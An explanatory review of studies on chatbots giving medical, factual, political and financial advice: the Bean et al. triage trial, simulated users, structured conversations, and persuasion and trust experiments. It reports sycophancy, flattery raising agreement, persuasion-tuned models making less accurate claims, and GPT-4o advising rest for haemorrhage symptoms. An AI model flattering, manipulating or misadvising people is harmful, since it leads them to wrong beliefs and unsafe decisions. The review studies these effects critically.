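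*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. In a randomized trial, 1,298 UK adults judged invented medical cases using either a chatbot or any other source they liked. The chatbot users were no better than the other group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a possible condition. However, the same models nearly always named one when they were given the whole case.

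### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten cases and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The conditions included a common cold, gallstones, a clot in the lungs and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each description included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

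Participants judged up to two cases each, imagining that they were ill at home. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. People in these groups had to send at least one message and could send as many more as they wanted. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

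Everyone then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
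|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | over 40% | no clear difference from chatbot users |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Over 40% of the control group named one, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All four groups tended to choose a less urgent level of care than the doctors had.

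The comparison for conditions may overstate the models' advantage, because wrong guesses were not penalized and a longer list is more likely to include a correct condition. People named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap between models and people is much smaller for the level of care, partly because the models did poorly even with the full case. They chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average, so a person who gave a model every detail and followed its advice would still have chosen wrongly about 44% of the time.

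### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for every condition the models mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. In 100 typical cases, the models would name a relevant condition in about 95 when given the full description and about 69 when talking to a person, and the person would name one in at most 34. Most of the drop from 95 to 34 came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

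This limits how much a better first message could achieve. At most about half of the relevant suggestions made it into people's answers. If everyone had sent the full case and the models had been right 95% of the time, the same rate would have given about 47%, which may be no better than the control group. (This is a rough estimate, since some people may have thought of the condition themselves, and a clearer description might also have produced a more convincing reply.)

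People had good reason to be unsure which suggestion to believe, because only 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of the conditions that people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The University of Oxford, the researchers' institution, says in its statement on the trial, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, that replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. The problem may persist in newer models, as *CARE-Bench* gives an example from May 2026 in which ChatGPT-5.5 gave mixed signals about what to do.

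### Inside the conversations

The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in 7 of those, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information slowly rather than all at once. This resembles the experiments with sharded instructions, except that some users in the trial never gave all the necessary information.

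One participant with a case of gallstones told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, which would probably have pointed to gallstones. The model could have asked about both in a single turn.

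Two other participants described the same subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a neck so stiff that they couldn't look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and told the user to rest in a dark, quiet room. The other reported a sudden headache that was the worst ever, a stiff neck, and trouble with light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room.

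Andrew Bean, the lead author, attributed the difference to "very, very small words". But the second message also included a new fact, the sudden onset, which is an important warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The first message should still have prompted an urgent warning, because a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, as GPT-4o's reply to the other user stated. Models' responses also vary from run to run, so one pair of conversations can't show how much the wording mattered.

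In two of the 30 conversations, the model first made correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model discussed. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Bean and colleagues also describe successful conversations in which the user steered the model away from an error. People without medical training can therefore sometimes correct a chatbot, but not if they stop after the first reply. Another user held back some information and later used it to check the model's suggestions. The sample is too small to show how common either behaviour is.

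### Why simulated users gave the wrong picture

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

Simulated users' scores also poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. For naming conditions, their scores on a case were unrelated to people's scores. For choosing the level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on cases where simulated users scored 10 points higher, and for two of the three models this link could be due to chance. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated users chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none, whereas people given the same case varied.

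The likely reason is that GPT-4o knows too much medicine to play a patient realistically. The researchers instructed it to have no medical knowledge, but that doesn't remove what it has learned about which symptoms matter or which of three suggested conditions fits best. Real participants could misjudge both. One model also can't reproduce the different habits of more than a thousand people, including those who forget to mention important details. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

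Exam questions were also a poor substitute for testing with users. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions, even when fewer than 20% of their users answered the corresponding case correctly.

### What the trial leaves open

Like logs of real conversations, the trial can't show whether longer conversations lead to better decisions, because participants chose how many messages to send. The trial also had no group that read a model's reply to the full case before deciding. Such a group would have shown how well people use good advice when the model has all the facts.

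Invented cases also leave out the fear and discomfort of being ill. The woman with the sore calf can feel where it hurts and answer questions that a written case doesn't cover. But she may be too worried, or too keen to avoid the clinic, to describe it clearly.

The models in the trial date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the version of GPT-4o it used had since been phased out, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should help when people leave out symptoms, but they won't necessarily help people recognise the right suggestion.

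In early 2026, a newer tool still had trouble choosing the right level of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health service, launched that January, on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. No members of the public took part, so these figures don't include any errors that users might add.

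### Giving the conversation a structure

Bean has argued that chatbots should ask questions as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write a perfect message. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 US adults ask about their own health concerns using both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for missing details, in random order. Participants rated the second version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns. It also had a different layout, with its best answer so far in a separate column, so the questions may not fully explain the higher ratings. The researchers told participants not to act on what they read, and the study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

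*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Google trial in which chatbots had a more limited job, helping 802 US adults prepare for a medical appointment. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash through the same app, and only the hidden instructions differed. The control chatbot could respond to health questions as it normally would. The structured one worked through up to ten steps, including asking about symptoms, explaining what might happen at the visit and drafting questions for the doctor. Both kept a written summary for the user and had instructions not to diagnose or recommend treatment.

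The next table shows the share of ratings that were positive (4 or 5 out of 5). For clinicians, a conversation counted as positive only if every relevant part of it was rated 4 or 5.

| Outcome | Control chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Users' ratings (79 and 381 conversations)** | | |
| Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Confident about making the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% |
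| Satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Likely to use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| **Clinicians' ratings (83 and 189 conversations)** | | |
| Comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Clinically appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for safety and appropriateness. After adjustment for differences between the groups, such as the type of visit, people who used the structured chatbot were still more likely to feel prepared, know what to ask and be satisfied. The other two differences in users' ratings were no longer clear.

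These results depend on a small part of the original sample. Tan and colleagues randomized 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started a conversation, and the researchers excluded conversations that were empty, off topic or otherwise ineligible. They kept 46% of the structured conversations and 37% of the control ones. If the structured chatbot made people more likely to write something usable, the two remaining groups may not be fully comparable. Clinicians also reviewed only completed conversations, and about 42% in each group were incomplete.

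Users' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, 59 respondents had seen a clinician. Among them, 71.7% of the structured group and 69.2% of the control group had raised the topics they had prepared, and the visit had matched expectations for 78.3% and 69.2%, respectively. Neither difference was significant, but only 13 of the 59 were in the control group.

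People in both groups could take as many turns as they liked, so the trial supports structured conversation rather than just longer conversation. One version of the structured chatbot normally asked one question at a time, while a more concise version could group questions and was meant to finish in 10–15 turns. The two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome.

These users were mostly preparing for a visit, whereas Bean's participants were deciding whether they needed one. A good list of questions for next week's appointment would not help the woman with the sore calf much if she needs an examination today. Clinicians did check whether the chatbots gave urgent warnings where necessary while asking about symptoms. They rated 94.2% of structured conversations and 97.6% of control ones positively on this, a difference that could be due to chance.

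### Trials that could fill the gap

Two other trials measure people's decisions directly, but neither appears to have published results. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial in China, randomly assigned people to use DeepSeek or a search engine and was designed to compare their answers with the guesses they first made without help. Its sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists it as completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants.

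The other trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, addresses both losses that Bean and colleagues found. Half of its planned 220 participants get a chatbot that asks targeted questions before suggesting anything. It then lists the possible conditions, roughly how likely each is, and a recommended level of care with brief reasons. The other half get a standard chatbot. Both groups use GPT-4o and can also search the web. The questions and the answer format change together, so if the new version does better, the trial won't show which one helped. The trial is due to finish in July 2027.

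## Whether conversation makes people trust the advice more

People in the medical trial often failed to use correct suggestions from a chatbot, but people can also accept wrong ones. Experiments suggest that a conversation usually persuades people more than a short statement does, but there is much less evidence that it makes them trust the adviser more.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments that examined both longer conversations and repeated ones. A longer conversation leaves time for more arguments in favor of the chatbot's advice, while repeated conversations let a person learn how often that advice is right.

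### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-ten size. The options were day five and day nine, and the correct answer is day nine.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered each one again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser built up a record of being right or wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, to test whether that record mattered. The conversations were short, at about six messages (three turns) each.

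In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after every conversation. They felt very unsure about the last question. If the model had been right all four times before, 95% of students switched to its answer, compared with 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, since unsure people may change their minds anyway. Feedback therefore reduced students' reliance on a bad adviser but did not eliminate it.

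Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The adviser's record then made no difference to the share who switched (90%, 88% and 89%). The students rated the accurate adviser as wrong less often than the others (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were just as willing to take advice from the inaccurate one.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder. The last question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the students had conversations, while the others saw only a one-line hint each time. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the last question:

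| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the differences between the good and bad advisers could be due to chance. With feedback, students relied far less on the bad adviser. But feedback also seems to have made them more willing to accept a good adviser's first mistake, since 67% did so with feedback and 38% without it. A record of good advice is useful only if the next piece of advice is about as reliable.

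Feedback is rarely this quick or clear outside an experiment. If the woman with the sore calf rests her leg and it feels better the next day, she can't tell whether the advice was good or she was lucky.

### A conversation or a one-line hint

Overall, 42% of the students in Experiment 3 switched to the wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. The hint consisted only of the words "The correct answer is" and the answer, while the conversations contained explanations and replies to the student's questions. The difference therefore shows how much an argued conversation adds to a bare assertion, but not how much of that comes from the back-and-forth. The instructions also described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", whereas students in the conversations were told to expect "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some students less willing to accept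 the hint.

It is also unclear whether conversation helps an adviser build trust over time. With feedback, a good record raised agreement by 46 percentage points in conversations and by 19 points for hints. But agreement with hints started low, and the odds of agreement rose by more similar amounts, roughly eightfold in conversations and fivefold for hints. In their main test, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two increases. On a second measure, the change in students' confidence, a good record helped more in conversation, though the result was only just significant. Students may simply have learned, without any rapport, that the adviser's answer was a good clue.

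### A conversation or a full argument

A fairer comparison gives people reasons in both formats. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison as part of a study of 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale before and after the model tried to persuade them. Some read a 200-word argument written by the model, and others talked with it for two to ten turns.

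Conversation moved opinions more than a short written argument did, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the written argument moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so the text alone achieved roughly two thirds of the conversation's effect.

The rest may not come from interaction either. The conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so people probably saw much more argument than in the 200-word text. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, ten more claims in the conversation would account for the whole difference. This calculation is rough because the researchers did not vary the number of claims directly. A better test would have one person talk to the model and another read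 the transcript, so that both see the same arguments.

A month later, 36–42% of the original change from conversations with GPT-4o remained. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models were also instructed to persuade, unlike most chatbots that give everyday advice.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how persuasive models and humans were, and found no significant difference in the gap when it compared eight tests of single messages with four of multi-turn conversations. This doesn't contradict the result above, because conversation could make both models and humans more persuasive without changing the gap. Four tests are also too few to rule out a moderate difference.

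### Reliance starts high

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants were US adults recruited online, 263 of whom made the final decisions. They received feedback but were not told whether the adviser was a person. GPT-5 won agreement in 83% of all conversations and the human advisers in 65%.

This doesn't show that people prefer an AI to a knowledgeable person, because the human advisers were other participants who had to defend an assigned answer, which they disagreed with about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

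GPT-5 was already more persuasive than the human advisers in the first conversation, before it had a track record. When it disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the human advisers. After four correct answers, its success rate was 90%, which is not significantly higher. But GPT-5 had mostly argued for correct answers in those first conversations, which inflated its starting rate. Correcting for this gives a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may build some trust. When GPT-5 had been right only half the time, its success rate on the last question was 55%.

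Errors had a clearer effect. In Experiment 1, the share of students who accepted the always-wrong adviser's answer when it differed from their own fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it when they see mistakes. This could not happen in Experiment 2, because nobody told the students about the mistakes.

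Longer conversations were not more persuasive. In Experiment 2, each additional message was associated with about 15% lower odds that the student would accept the adviser's answer, and Experiments 3 and 4 found no relationship. Participants could end a conversation early, so easily convinced participants may have stopped sooner while doubters kept asking questions. Persistent doubters could also get a model to change its answer. Across the experiments, models abandoned their assigned answer in 4% of conversations, and when they did, their success rate in disagreements fell from 71% to 8%.

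### Asking an AI to explain its decision

In these experiments, people received the advice through conversation. Conversation can also be used to explain advice that a person has already received, which might help them judge whether to follow it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each assessed ten loan applications. For each application, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

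One group saw only the verdict. The others could also look up explanations, such as which details about the applicant had mattered most and what change would have reversed the verdict. A dashboard showed these explanations under separate tabs. Two chatbots offered them through buttons and menus, and one of the two chatbots also referred to the reasons the person had given for their first decision. A third chatbot used GPT-4 and let people type any question.

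| Explanation | Followed correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot with buttons, using the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
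| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation made people less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, and the GPT-4 chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the dashboard. People who used the chatbot also understood less well which details had led to the AI's verdict, even though they spent the longest on the task. The researchers suggest that fluent explanations made people think they understood the system when they didn't. The figures in the third column are imprecise because the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications.

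The button-based chatbot helped people accept correct advice, raising the rate from 35% with no explanation to 60%. It was not significantly better than the dashboard, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Every group scored below the 70% they would have reached by always following the AI. He and colleagues write that the conversational version improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in either.

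In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot users reported less mental effort and finished the easier tasks faster, though both benefits shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither format had a consistent advantage in accuracy. Despite the chatbot's benefits, participants did not prefer it as the only basis for later decisions.

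### Influence that ratings miss

In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, arguments tailored to each person changed how participants ranked the stocks but did not detectably change how they rated the chatbot. In every group, the chatbot made the same six-step argument using the same evidence. For some participants, it also matched its tone to their personality, but this had no reliable effect once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

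Participants noticed the tailoring and reported being more influenced by it. Tailoring changed how they ranked the stocks, but it did not affect how far their stated likelihood of investing moved towards the chatbot's favourite. It may have reordered stocks that they already found about equally attractive.

The tailored conversations were about one message shorter on average, so extra turns don't explain the effect. A single tailored message might have worked as well. In the political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization added less than half a point to persuasion. Personalization may matter more for investments because a person's income and time horizon are good reasons to choose one stock over another.

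Ratings were also a poor guide in a voice experiment. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 UK adults to rate on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed the question with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to hold to one side, the other or neither, but not to persuade anyone.

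Compared with the control group, participants' opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other side. They moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" even when the model had no assigned position. Participants still found the three versions about equally persuasive.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as affirming the user's view or softening any challenge until it had little force. People who had sycophantic conversations felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more than other people's did. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy affects how a conversation feels, but that the arguments are what shape people's opinions.

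That may be right, but the evidence is weak. About 90% of the conversations counted as sycophantic, which left only around 40 for comparison. The estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be as large as the 0.38-point shift produced by arguing for "too far". The researchers also observed sycophancy rather than assigning it.

Jones and colleagues found a different pattern for flattery, a narrower behaviour. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing with the model were about 2.5 times as high if it flattered them in its first message. This too is a correlation, and a model may flatter people who already seem receptive. But people have little reason to defend their first answer to a physics question, so praise could plausibly have more effect there than in an argument about feminism.

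### When conversation helps people judge advice

Conversation can also help people tell good advice from bad. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted the adviser's answer after a conversation in 81% of disagreements when it was true and 48% when it was false. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. If the adviser were right in half of all disagreements, students would end up with the right answer about 67% of the time after a conversation and 47% after a hint. A false answer is harder to defend when students can ask questions about it, and a hint gives them nothing to examine.

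This benefit depended on how confident participants were at the start. Across the four experiments, participants who were 90% confident in their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People usually consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when the conversation did least to help them tell true claims from false ones. Confidence was also an unreliable sign of accuracy, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

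Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. They also cite research in which dialogue led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations did.

Thinking carefully about an argument may protect people better than knowing the subject. In the first three experiments, participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no clear difference. The researchers did not pay participants for correct answers, and people might think harder about a decision that affects their health or savings.

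Users who think carefully about advice still need information to judge it by. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot replies they studied used phrases suggesting outside authority, such as references to research or experts, but only 1.33% of the saved replies contained a web address.

Users questioned chatbots more in conversations about technical help than in those about writing. Of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in the most sceptical tenth of the whole collection, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users can often try a technical fix and see whether it works. The woman with the sore calf may not find out that the advice she got was wrong until her leg gets worse, so she needs to check it against a source outside the conversation before she decides to stay at home.
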